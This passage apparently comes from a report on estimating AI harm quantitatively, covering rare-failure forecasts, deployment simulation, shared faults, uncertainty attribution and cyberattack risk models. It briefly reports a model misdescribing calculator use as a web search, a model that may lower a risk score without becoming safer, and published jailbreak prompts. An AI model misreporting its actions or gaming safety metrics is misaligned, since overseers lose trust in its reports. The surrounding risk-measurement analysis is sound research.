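*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It measured the chance that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment set of 2,050. Forecasts can therefore be inaccurate even when the deployment set is only about eight times the size of the test set.

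They trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation among the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of query, the forecast is too low, because the line describes only the other queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by producing the harmful text later in its answer. They found no sign of this when they sampled longer answers, but their largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

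Angell and colleagues reduced the sampling needed for the first step, estimating elicitation probabilities. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change by giving each answer a lower weight. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely as it would have been from the original. The estimated rate for the original model is 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

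Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. An analyst who counts exposure in requests should therefore include retries.

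### When real queries differ from test queries

Multiplying a measured rate by a larger volume assumes that the added conversations are like the tested ones. Suppose an office assistant fails in 1 in 10 million ordinary conversations but in 1 in 100 conversations about medicines. Among its first users, 1 conversation in 10,000 is about medicines, so 100 million conversations a year produce about 110 failures. The maker then opens the product to the public, and volume grows to a billion conversations a year. Scaling the original rate gives 1,100 failures. But if the new users ask about medicines more often, so that the share rises to 1 in 1,000, the average failure rate will rise and the same model will produce about 10,100 failures.

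Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using prompts generated by a fixed mathematical rule. The estimates varied substantially with the rule. The researchers say their results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

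Testing on real conversations is the most direct remedy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and later compared the rates with those in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

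The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over a billion answers, that would be 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. On average, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate than that assumption for most of the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

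Changes in what people asked caused less of the error than the researchers had expected. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation software and the real product, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging for successive versions of one chatbot, but it is weaker evidence for a product that gains new tools or a new group of users. The study left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files.

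Replaying real conversations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens in one of every 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### One fault in every copy

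An estimate can have the right expected number of failures and still be badly wrong about the chance of a year with far more failures than expected. Users of a chatbot talk to copies of the same model, so a fault in the model or its software can affect all of them at once.

Suppose a service has a billion conversations a year and an average failure rate of 1 in 10 million. In one case, each conversation fails independently. In the other, the company releases one update a year, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes 1 in 100,000 conversations fail, and no conversations fail without the fault.

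| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | Almost zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 150 failures | About 1 in a million | 1% |
| Failures in a year with the fault | Not applicable | About 10,000 |

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ puts the chance of at least one failure close to 100%, but with the shared fault the true chance is 1%. The formula also doesn't show that a bad year would bring 10,000 failures.

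The reason is that the failure rate itself varies from year to year. If P is the rate in a given year and N the number of conversations, the variance of the number of failures is approximately

N × average(P) + N² × variance(P).

The variance of the yearly total has two parts. The first comes from independent chance and matters less relative to the expected total as volume grows. The second comes from shared faults and grows with the square of the expected total. A larger user base therefore makes the yearly total more predictable only if failures are independent.

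The sample size for estimating how often updates introduce shared faults is the number of updates. Running more test conversations does not increase it, because they all test the same version. After 20 updates without such a fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is still 14% per update, and even that assumes the next update resembles the earlier ones. An analyst should therefore estimate shared faults as a separate pathway, with the update as the exposure unit and the number of conversations it reaches as part of the severity.

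Attackers can produce a similar pattern without any update. If one person finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and publishes it, the same prompt will probably work on every copy. Later attempts are then not independent draws from the pool of queries that the testers sampled.

A gradual rollout reduces the damage from a faulty update only if the company notices the fault in time. Suppose it gives the update to 1% of users for a week, covering about 190,000 conversations, and withdraws it if anything fails. A faulty update would cause about two failures in that week on average, but it would have a 15% chance of causing none, and the company would then release it to everyone.

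## Finding which term drives the spread of the result

An analyst who puts a range on both the capability term and the exposure term also gets a range for their product. The analyst then needs to find which term accounts for most of that range's width, because better evidence about the other term would barely narrow it.

When an estimate is the product of two terms, raising either one by 10% raises the estimate by 10%, so this test can't show which term drives the spread. EPA's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the agency's guidance on assessing contaminated sites, points this out and describes a better test, which weights each term by its range or its relative spread. A failure rate that could be ten times higher than expected then counts for more than a number of users that could be 20% higher.

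The weights are useful only if every range describes the same kind of spread. A range of 1 to 50 conversations a week for a chatbot's users, for example, could describe variability between users or epistemic uncertainty about their average. Two-stage simulation models the two separately.

### One loop for ignorance, one for real differences

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. A one-stage simulation draws all the inputs together. A two-stage simulation, which EPA calls two-dimensional, puts one loop inside another:

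1. The outer loop draws a value for each quantity that has one true but unknown value, such as the system's failure rate.
2. The inner loop keeps those values fixed and draws thousands of people or uses, which differ from one another.
3. The computer records a summary of the inner loop, such as the risk to the average user or to a user at the 95th percentile.
4. The outer loop draws new values, and the process repeats.

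Each summary then has a spread that comes only from lack of knowledge. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's methods, notes that this separation works for any summary of the differences between people that matters to a decision-maker.

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has the same chance of a harmful answer. The best guess is 1 in 10,000, but the true chance could be five times higher or lower. Half the users have fewer than 100 conversations a year, and one in twenty has more than 1,000.

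| User | Harmful answers per year, best guess | Range from the unknown failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median user, 100 conversations | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 |
| User at the 95th percentile, 1,000 conversations | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 |

The difference between the rows is variability, and the range within each row is epistemic uncertainty. More testing would narrow the range in each row, but the heavy user would still get ten times as many harmful answers as the median user. A one-stage simulation would combine variability and uncertainty in a single curve, and a reader who saw 0.05 on it could not tell whether that value belonged to a median user of a bad system or a fairly heavy user of an ordinary one.

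*Hierarchical Second-Order Monte Carlo Simulation for Uncertainty Quantification* separates differences between pupils from the researchers' uncertainty in a study of polluted air and cancer risk at a school. For a pupil at the 95th percentile, it estimates a lifetime risk of about 2.5 in a million, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 0.9 to 5.7 in a million.

EPA advises assessors to rank the inputs twice, using the inner loop to find the main sources of variability and the outer loop to find the main sources of uncertainty. The two rankings can differ. Adults vary a lot in how much tap water they drink, but surveys have measured this well, so it adds variability but little uncertainty. The average concentration of a pollutant in the soil often adds uncertainty but little variability. In EPA's illustration, increasing the number of soil samples from 25 to 50 narrows the range around the 95th-percentile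 risk.

Individual differences mostly cancel out in the total harm across millions of users, unless one fault affects everybody at once. When they cancel out, nearly all of the spread in the total comes from the outer loop. The inner loop is still needed to calculate the average correctly and to show who bears most of the risk.

Sorting the inputs into the two loops takes judgement. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) warns that standard data analysis tends to overstate variability, because it counts measurement errors as real differences, and to understate uncertainty, because it includes only the random error within a data set.

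Many estimates don't need this analysis. In a white paper on probabilistic methods, EPA (2014) notes that simulation adds little when a rough estimate known to be too high already shows negligible risk, or when preventing the harm would cost less than the analysis.

### Four methods at one contaminated lake

The choice of method can matter more than the uncertainty in any input. *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (Simon, 1999) compared four methods on the same data.

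From 1955 to 1977, a factory in South Carolina released waste water containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, into a creek. The PCBs reached Lake Hartwell and built up in its fish. Simon estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people who ate the fish, using 64 fish samples from the contaminated part of the lake and a survey of 52 anglers. The ranges in this table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of uncertainty:

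| Method | Risk to a median angler | Risk to an angler at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage simulation | 2.2 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| Two-stage, PCB concentration unknown | 2.1 to 2.5 in 10,000 | 2.3 to 2.4 in 1,000 |
| Two-stage, fish consumption unknown | 1.1 to 5.9 in 10,000 | 1.8 to 3.3 in 1,000 |
| Microexposure event analysis | 0.12 to 0.75 in 10,000 | 0.06 to 0.72 in 1,000 |

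The second and third rows show that uncertainty about the concentration of PCBs in the fish hardly affects the median angler's estimated risk, while uncertainty about how much fish people eat changes it more than fivefold. A better survey of anglers would therefore have been more useful than more fish samples.

That conclusion depends on how Simon chose the range for consumption. He took the lower limit from national data on people in the southeast who eat fish, and the upper limit from a study of Native American communities on the Columbia River who fish for subsistence. These groups differ from the anglers at Lake Hartwell, so he probably counted some real differences between populations as uncertainty in the outer loop.

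Simon's estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2.0 in 10,000 to 3.3 in 1,000, a factor of about 16. Most of that gap came from different assumptions about future PCB concentrations in the fish, rather than from either input. The first three methods assumed that the concentration would stay constant. Microexposure event analysis follows each simulated person through life in steps of several years, so it could include a forecast that concentrations would rise for three years and then fall to almost nothing within 20, as clean sediment covered the lake bed. Including this forecast reduced the estimated risk about tenfold, even though the simulated people also ate fish from the lake for longer.

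The ranking of inputs also changed. The number of years a person ate the fish was the most influential input in the first three methods. In the fourth, the number of meals a month was the most influential, and the concentration had much more influence than in the other three.

A simulation can attribute spread only to quantities that the analyst allows to vary. An analyst might assume that an AI model's safeguards work equally well all year, even though attackers share new tricks and the developer responds. The first three methods rely on the same kind of assumption, and ranking the inputs would not reveal the problem. EPA therefore recommends running plausible alternative models as well as varying the inputs of one model.

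### A capability term uncertain by a factor of 10

When the estimate is a simple product, an analyst can often find each term's share of the spread without a simulation. In an invented example, vulnerability is fixed and the analyst is estimating the number of harmful events in a year. The capability term has a median of 1 in 100,000 per conversation, and the analyst is 95% confident that the true value is within a factor of 10 of the median. The exposure term has a median of 100 million conversations, and the analyst is 95% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3. The median number of events is therefore 1,000.

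Assume that both terms are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This suits a quantity that could be several times too high or too low. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Convert each range to a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, 95% of the values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation is therefore ln 10 / 1.96 = 1.17 for the logarithm of the capability term and ln 3 / 1.96 = 0.56 for that of the exposure term.
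2. Square these to get the variances, 1.38 and 0.31.
3. Add the variances to get 1.69. This is correct if the two terms are independent, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.
4. Divide each variance by the total. The capability term contributes about 81% and the exposure term about 19%.

The square root of 1.69 is 1.30, and e raised to the power 1.96 × 1.30 is 12.8. The 95% range is therefore a factor of 12.8 each way, or about 78 to 12,800 events. Multiplying the two factors would give a factor of 30, which is too wide because the two terms are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

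Learning the exposure exactly would shrink the range only from a factor of 12.8 to a factor of 10, while learning the capability term exactly would shrink it to a factor of 3.

The uncertainty also raises the expected harm. The mean number of events is about 2,330, more than twice the median of 1,000, because the possible values extend much further above the median than below it. An analyst who used the product of the medians as the expected harm would understate it by more than half.

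The same pattern is common for chemicals. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) says that dose–response values are often more uncertain than exposure. In its example of lead in drinking water, the body's absorption of lead is more uncertain than the amount of water people drink. The pattern need not hold for AI. If a well-tested product has not launched, its failure rate could be uncertain by a factor of 3 and its use by a factor of 10, which would swap the two terms' shares of the spread.

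### When the terms are correlated

The third step assumed independence. If the two terms are correlated, the variance of the logarithm of their product has a third part:

variance(ln C) + variance(ln E) + 2 × correlation × sd(ln C) × sd(ln E).

Here C is the capability term, E the exposure term, and sd the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the third part is 2 × 0.5 × 1.17 × 0.56, or 0.66, and the total variance is 2.35. The capability term alone accounts for 59% of this and the exposure term alone for 13%. The other 28% comes from the correlation between the two terms, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

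| Correlation | 95% range each way | Range of events | Mean number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Factor of 7.4 | 136 to 7,400 | 1,680 |
| 0 | Factor of 12.8 | 78 to 12,800 | 2,330 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 20.2 | 49 to 20,200 | 3,240 |
| 1 | Factor of 30 | 33 to 30,000 | 4,510 |

The median is 1,000 in every row, so an analyst who reports only the median would not notice the effect of the correlation. Increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises the mean by 39%.

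Analysts rarely have the data to calculate this correlation. When an analyst suspects a dependency but cannot measure it, EPA recommends testing a range of assumed dependencies and reporting how much the results change. The agency considers this especially important for the high end of the distribution. In the example, the upper limit more than doubles as the correlation rises from 0 to 1.

### Three ways to assign the shares

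When an estimate has more than two inputs, or its formula is more complicated than a product, analysts use general measures of how much each input contributes to the spread of the result. Three are common, and they differ in how they treat correlated inputs.

A first-order variance-based index, often called a Sobol index, is the fraction of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned one input exactly. If Y is the result and X the input, the index is

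variance(average(Y given X)) / variance(Y).

For independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to at most 100%. Any remainder comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For correlated inputs, each index still measures the share of the variance that learning that input would remove, but these shares can overlap. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, learning the capability term would remove 90% of the variance of the logarithm and learning the exposure term would remove 56%. The sum is 146% because learning either term also reveals something about the other.

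Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The analyst learns the inputs in every possible order, records how much variance each one removes, and averages over the orders. In the correlated example, if the analyst learns the capability term first, it removes 90% of the variance and the exposure term removes the other 10%. In the other order, the exposure term removes 56% and the capability term removes 44%. The averages are 67% for capability and 33% for exposure. Shapley shares of variance add up to 100% even when the inputs are dependent, but they divide the overlap by a fairness rule that doesn't identify its cause.

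Emanuele Borgonovo's index measures how much learning one input would change the whole distribution of the result. The analyst measures the area between the result's probability curves before and after learning the input's value, averages that area over the input's possible values, and halves it. An index of 0 means that learning the input would not change the distribution, and an index near 1 means that it would change it almost completely. The index also works when inputs are dependent, but the indices for different inputs do not add up to 1 and cannot be read as shares.

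| Measure | Capability and exposure, no correlation | Capability and exposure, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 81% and 19% | 90% and 56% |
| Shapley share of variance | 81% and 19% | 67% and 33% |
| Borgonovo's index | 0.52 and 0.15 | 0.62 and 0.34 |

The first two measures also depend on the scale. The percentages in the table apply to the logarithm of the number of events. For the number itself, if capability and exposure are uncorrelated, the first-order indices are 67% for capability and 8% for exposure. The remaining 25% comes from their interaction, because an extra million conversations cause more harm when the failure rate is high. Borgonovo's index is the same on both scales, but an analyst who reports a variance share should state the scale. Logarithms are usually the better choice when readers think of uncertainty as a multiplicative factor.

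### Shares that change with the forecast horizon

Climate scientists have divided uncertainty in a similar way. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used temperature forecasts from 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios. They separated the variance into natural fluctuations of the climate, disagreement between the models, and differences between the scenarios.

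For regional climate forecasts one or two decades ahead, most of the spread came from natural fluctuations and disagreement between models. Differences between emissions scenarios contributed more over longer periods, and for global temperature they were the largest source of spread by the end of the century. Disagreement between models resembles uncertainty about the capability term, since one is about how the climate responds to a given amount of emissions and the other is about what an AI system does on a given occasion. The scenarios resemble the exposure term because both are about what people will do.

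The invented system could follow the same course. Suppose its capability term remains uncertain by a factor of 10, while forecasts of its use become less certain each year:

| Year of forecast | Exposure uncertain by a factor of | Capability share | Exposure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 97% | 3% |
| Second | 3 | 81% | 19% |
| Third | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Fifth | 30 | 31% | 69% |

A claim that capability drives the uncertainty therefore needs a date. This table also assumes that the configured system stays the same for five years. If the developer replaces the model each year, uncertainty about what later models can do will also grow.

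In the climate precedent, the variance between scenarios depends on which scenarios the researchers include and how much weight each gets, so adding a more extreme scenario would raise that variance's share of the total without any new evidence. The same problem applies to AI, but the analyst can avoid it by calculating the shares separately for each release condition.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

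According to the methodology that Murray and colleagues proposed for AI, one purpose of a risk model is to find the largest sources of uncertainty so that developers know which evaluations to run next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), a study led by the nonprofit SaferAI, applies that methodology to cyberattacks in nine models. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a powerful state that steals secrets. The other models cover data theft with bought passwords, brokers who sell access to networks, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

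Each model estimates the expected damage from cyberattacks, in dollars per year, by multiplying the usual four factors: the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker (exposure), the success rate (capability), and the damage per successful attack (severity). The success rate is the product of the probabilities that each step of an attack succeeds, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked.

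The researchers ran each model at three levels of AI capability:

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives attackers negligible help |
| Best models of 2025 | Solves 55% of Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of tasks on 40 real software flaws |
| Saturated | Solves every task in both benchmarks |

The researchers based the baseline on data from past attacks, which specialists checked. To estimate the effect of AI, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the factors only for ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the researchers simulated experts by prompting copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

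For each run, the simulation picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's ranges. This preserves correlations between an expert's estimates. For example, an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to make each attack more successful. Drawing the number of attackers from one expert and the success rate from another would lose that correlation and make the total look less uncertain than it is.

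### What the cyberattack models found

The best AI of 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models, most of all for amateur phishing. AI that solved every benchmark task raised it further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more.

Expected damage fell in two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were wide and skewed, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowers the mean. In the invented system, reducing the capability term's uncertainty from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would lower its mean by 41% without changing its median. Some of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore come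 from how the simulated experts draw ranges rather than from how AI affects attackers.

The researchers compared simulated and human experts on the one model that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' estimates were also too low in the other eight models, those models understate the exposure term more than the capability term.

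The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The researchers point out that this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no comparable upper limit. Even so, the difference suggests that exposure may be a large source of uncertainty in estimates of harm from misuse.

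### What drove the rise and what drove the uncertainty

The study used Shapley values to explain the rise in expected damage, not its uncertainty. Since the factors multiply, each one's Shapley value is the logarithm of the multiple by which it increases. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the attempts per attacker by 1.1, the success rate by 1.6 and the damage by 1.2. Expected damage rises by a factor of about 3.2, and the four factors account for 35%, 8%, 41% and 16% of the rise, respectively. The first two are the exposure factors, which together account for 43%.

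No single factor was the main driver in all nine models. A factor that was crucial in one model could be irrelevant, or even negative, in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of arrest and limited infrastructure.

Murray and colleagues also report the number of attacks and the chance of success separately, which matches the division into exposure and capability. The number of attacks rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. With the best AI of 2025, the success rate rose in every model except data theft and state espionage. In the data theft model, the effect of AI therefore comes from more attacks rather than a higher success rate.

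The researchers calculated Borgonovo's index for each factor at each capability level to measure how much it contributed to the uncertainty in total damage. All four factors contributed similar amounts, and learning the value of any one would still leave much of the spread. In nearly every model, total damage became more uncertain as AI capability rose.

The two analyses can produce different results for the same factor. If everyone agreed that AI would exactly double the number of attempts, attempts would have a large Shapley value and a Borgonovo index of zero. A defender who wants to know where AI is changing attacks most needs the Shapley value, while a laboratory deciding what to study next needs the Borgonovo index.

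The index also depends on the ranges the experts gave. The researchers checked whether each human expert gave wider ranges for answers further from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some of the ranges are probably poor guides to how uncertain the experts should be. The distributions also had fixed upper limits. A few catastrophic attacks may cause much of the real damage, and the researchers think modelling them separately would improve the estimates. Doing so could well make damage per attack the largest source of uncertainty.

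### Capability inside an exposure factor

The four factors do not fully separate capability from exposure, because the experts estimated the number of attackers and their attempts from the same benchmark scores they used for the success rate. A higher score could therefore raise the exposure term as well as the capability term, for example if better AI lets more people carry out the attack.

Within one capability level, the benchmark score is fixed, so uncertainty about it does not contribute to Borgonovo's index. But the uncertainty in the number of attackers still includes uncertainty about how many people would attack without AI and about how many more would do so with an AI that has this score. Crime statistics could help to estimate the number without AI, but estimating the increase requires evidence about how attackers respond to new tools. An analyst who treated the index for attackers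 as a measure of uncertainty about exposure alone would not know which evidence to collect.

To separate the two, an analyst could ask experts for the baseline number of attackers and for the multiplier due to AI, then calculate an index for each. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can use all of the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified model with downloadable weights. They say that an analyst could add a factor for the chance of getting this access, and that this factor will become more important as safeguards improve.

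The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They call the results illustrative and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. Comparisons between the nine models also need care, because human experts estimated only one of them.

AISI's 2026 tests on simulated company networks show that the study's middle level is also out of date. These tests differ from Cybench and BountyBench, so they can't place a model exactly on the study's scale, but a model that can take over a whole network is clearly more capable than one that solves 55% of Cybench. An analyst who uses the nine models today should start with the results for saturated benchmarks and should not treat those results as an upper limit.

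## When capability and exposure move together

A better AI model may attract more attackers and also make each attack more likely to succeed. This correlation can widen the range of a harm estimate and shift its average. It can also reverse the ranking of two pathways, so that an organisation that ignores it spends its money on the less harmful one. This can happen even when analysts have described both pathways well and have the right average for every term.

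### Four causes of correlation

| Cause | Usual correlation between the terms | Error from multiplying averages |
|---|---|---|
| Better systems attract more users | Positive for misuse, often negative for accidents | Too low for misuse, too high for accidents |
| Better systems attract more attackers | Positive | Too low |
| Known danger leads to tighter access | Negative | Too high |
| Wide use leads defenders to adapt | Negative | Too high |

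The best evidence is about ordinary users. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 language models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to models from many companies. After each of three major releases in early 2025, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without a visible drop in use of rival models.

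An estimate of harm should distinguish use that moves from an older model from use that is new. Suppose a new model fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the old one in 2 in 10,000. If a million conversations move to the new model, there will be 100 fewer failures. If the new model leads people to have a million extra conversations, there will be 100 more. In this example, failure rate and use are negatively correlated, because the model that fails less often attracts more use. For misuse, the correlation between a model's ability to help cause harm and its use is more likely to be positive, because the skills that attract ordinary users, such as writing good code, can also help criminals.

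Capability is only one reason people adopt a model. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more and scored lower on a coding test (60% against 73%). Google was still limiting access to the Gemini model at the time, which may explain part of the gap. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, lists release timing, price expectations and the cost of switching among the other influences on demand.

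Long-run growth in use is weaker evidence that capability affects exposure than a jump in use after a model release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Models improved over the same period, but two quantities that rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other.

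The evidence about attackers is mostly expert judgement. In the cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues, the estimated number of criminals who attack small companies rose with AI capability, while the estimated number who attack large ones barely changed.

Access restrictions can make exposure low when capability is high. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model may limit the model to vetted users. But if the developer's tests miss the ability, it may release the model to everyone.

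Defenders adapt after a delay. If many criminals use the same model to write phishing messages, companies will retrain their staff and adjust their filters, and fewer messages will succeed. Murray and colleagues left such responses out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

Protection can also increase exposure. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood does come. Users of an AI system might similarly give it more important work after its developer makes it safer.

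### How correlation reverses a ranking

Suppose a developer can work on only one of two pathways. In pathway A, nobody knows yet whether the developer's next model will be good or bad at a certain kind of fraud, and the two cases are equally likely. If the model is bad at it, 10% of attempts will succeed, access will stay open and criminals will make 900 attempts. If the model is good at it, 90% of attempts will succeed, but the developer will restrict access and criminals will make only 100 attempts. In pathway B, 40% of attempts will succeed and criminals will make 400 attempts in both cases.

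| | Success rate | Attempts, in thousands | Successes, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway A, weak model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Pathway A, strong model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Pathway A, averages multiplied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pathway B, both cases | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Pathway A leads to 90 successful frauds whichever model the developer ends up with, but multiplying the averages gives 250. This makes A look worse than pathway B, for which the same calculation gives 160. The covariance between the two terms is −0.16, which is the average of their product (0.09) minus the product of their averages (0.25).

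This result depends on the developer noticing that the strong model is dangerous. Suppose the developer's tests miss the danger a quarter of the time. There is then a 12.5% chance that the model is strong and stays open to everyone, in which case 810 of the 900 attempts succeed. The expected number of frauds in pathway A rises to 0.875 × 90 + 0.125 × 810, or 180, which makes A the worse pathway. An analyst therefore needs to know how reliable the tests are as well as how the developer would respond to the results.

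### Cox's criticism of the product formula

The longest argument about correlated terms concerns terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which the Federation of American Scientists also uses, to decide which sites to protect. Threat here means only the probability of an attack, so it corresponds to the exposure term, vulnerability to the capability term, and consequence to severity.

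Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between its factors. He also objected that the resulting risks can't simply be added. If one attacker can strike either of two ports but not both, for example, guarding one may just send the attacker to the other. For the same reason, a list of risk scores doesn't show how best to divide a budget. Cox considered the numbers themselves subjective and ambiguous, and thought analysts should model how an intelligent opponent pursues its goals instead of directly assigning probabilities to its actions.

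*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates the ambiguity with an attacker who waits for a good opportunity. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success on nine days out of ten and an 80% chance on the tenth. Someone who attacks every day makes ten attempts and succeeds in 26% of them on average. Someone who waits for the best day makes one attempt, with an 80% chance of success. The target is equally well defended in both cases, so "the probability that an attack succeeds" has no single value until the analyst specifies how the attacker decides when to strike.

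### An attacker who investigates first

Brown and Cox's main example has two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The attacker has the resources for only one attack and always chooses the one more likely to succeed.

The defender can spend its whole budget on one target, which would reduce the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split the budget, which would reduce them to 200,000 at either target. A defender using a conventional analysis would predict attack B, because 60% is more than 30%, and put the whole budget into defending against it.

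Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether attack B would work, but can't do the same for attack A. There is a 60% chance that the attacker learns B will work, carries it out and succeeds. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker learns B will fail and tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The probability that the attacker succeeds with A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%.

| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker uses B | Lives saved if the attacker uses A | Expected lives saved |
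|---|---|---|---|
| All against B | 0.6 × 900,000 | None | 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 0.6 × 800,000 | 0.12 × 800,000 | 576,000 |

Splitting the defence is better by 36,000 lives. The conventional analysis fails because the attacker acts on information that the defender doesn't have. The attacker's research also makes trying attack B and succeeding at it strongly correlated, because the attacker tries B only when it will work. The probability that the attacker tries B and succeeds is therefore 60%, not the 36% obtained by multiplying a 60% chance of an attack by a 60% chance of success.

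The margin is small and depends on the invented numbers. If splitting the budget reduced deaths to 250,000 instead of 200,000, the two plans would save the same number of lives. The recommendation also changes if the attacker's research is less informative. Brown and Cox consider research that could move the estimate only to 40% or 80% for B and to 25% or 35% for A. B is then the better choice for the attacker whatever the research shows, so the conventional analysis correctly recommends spending the whole budget on B.

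Publishing an estimate can change the attacks it describes, whereas publishing an earthquake forecast does not change the earthquake. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, publishing the ranking makes it wrong. If they are unsure what will work and choose the attack that the defender considers most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will come true.

### The defence of probabilistic assessment

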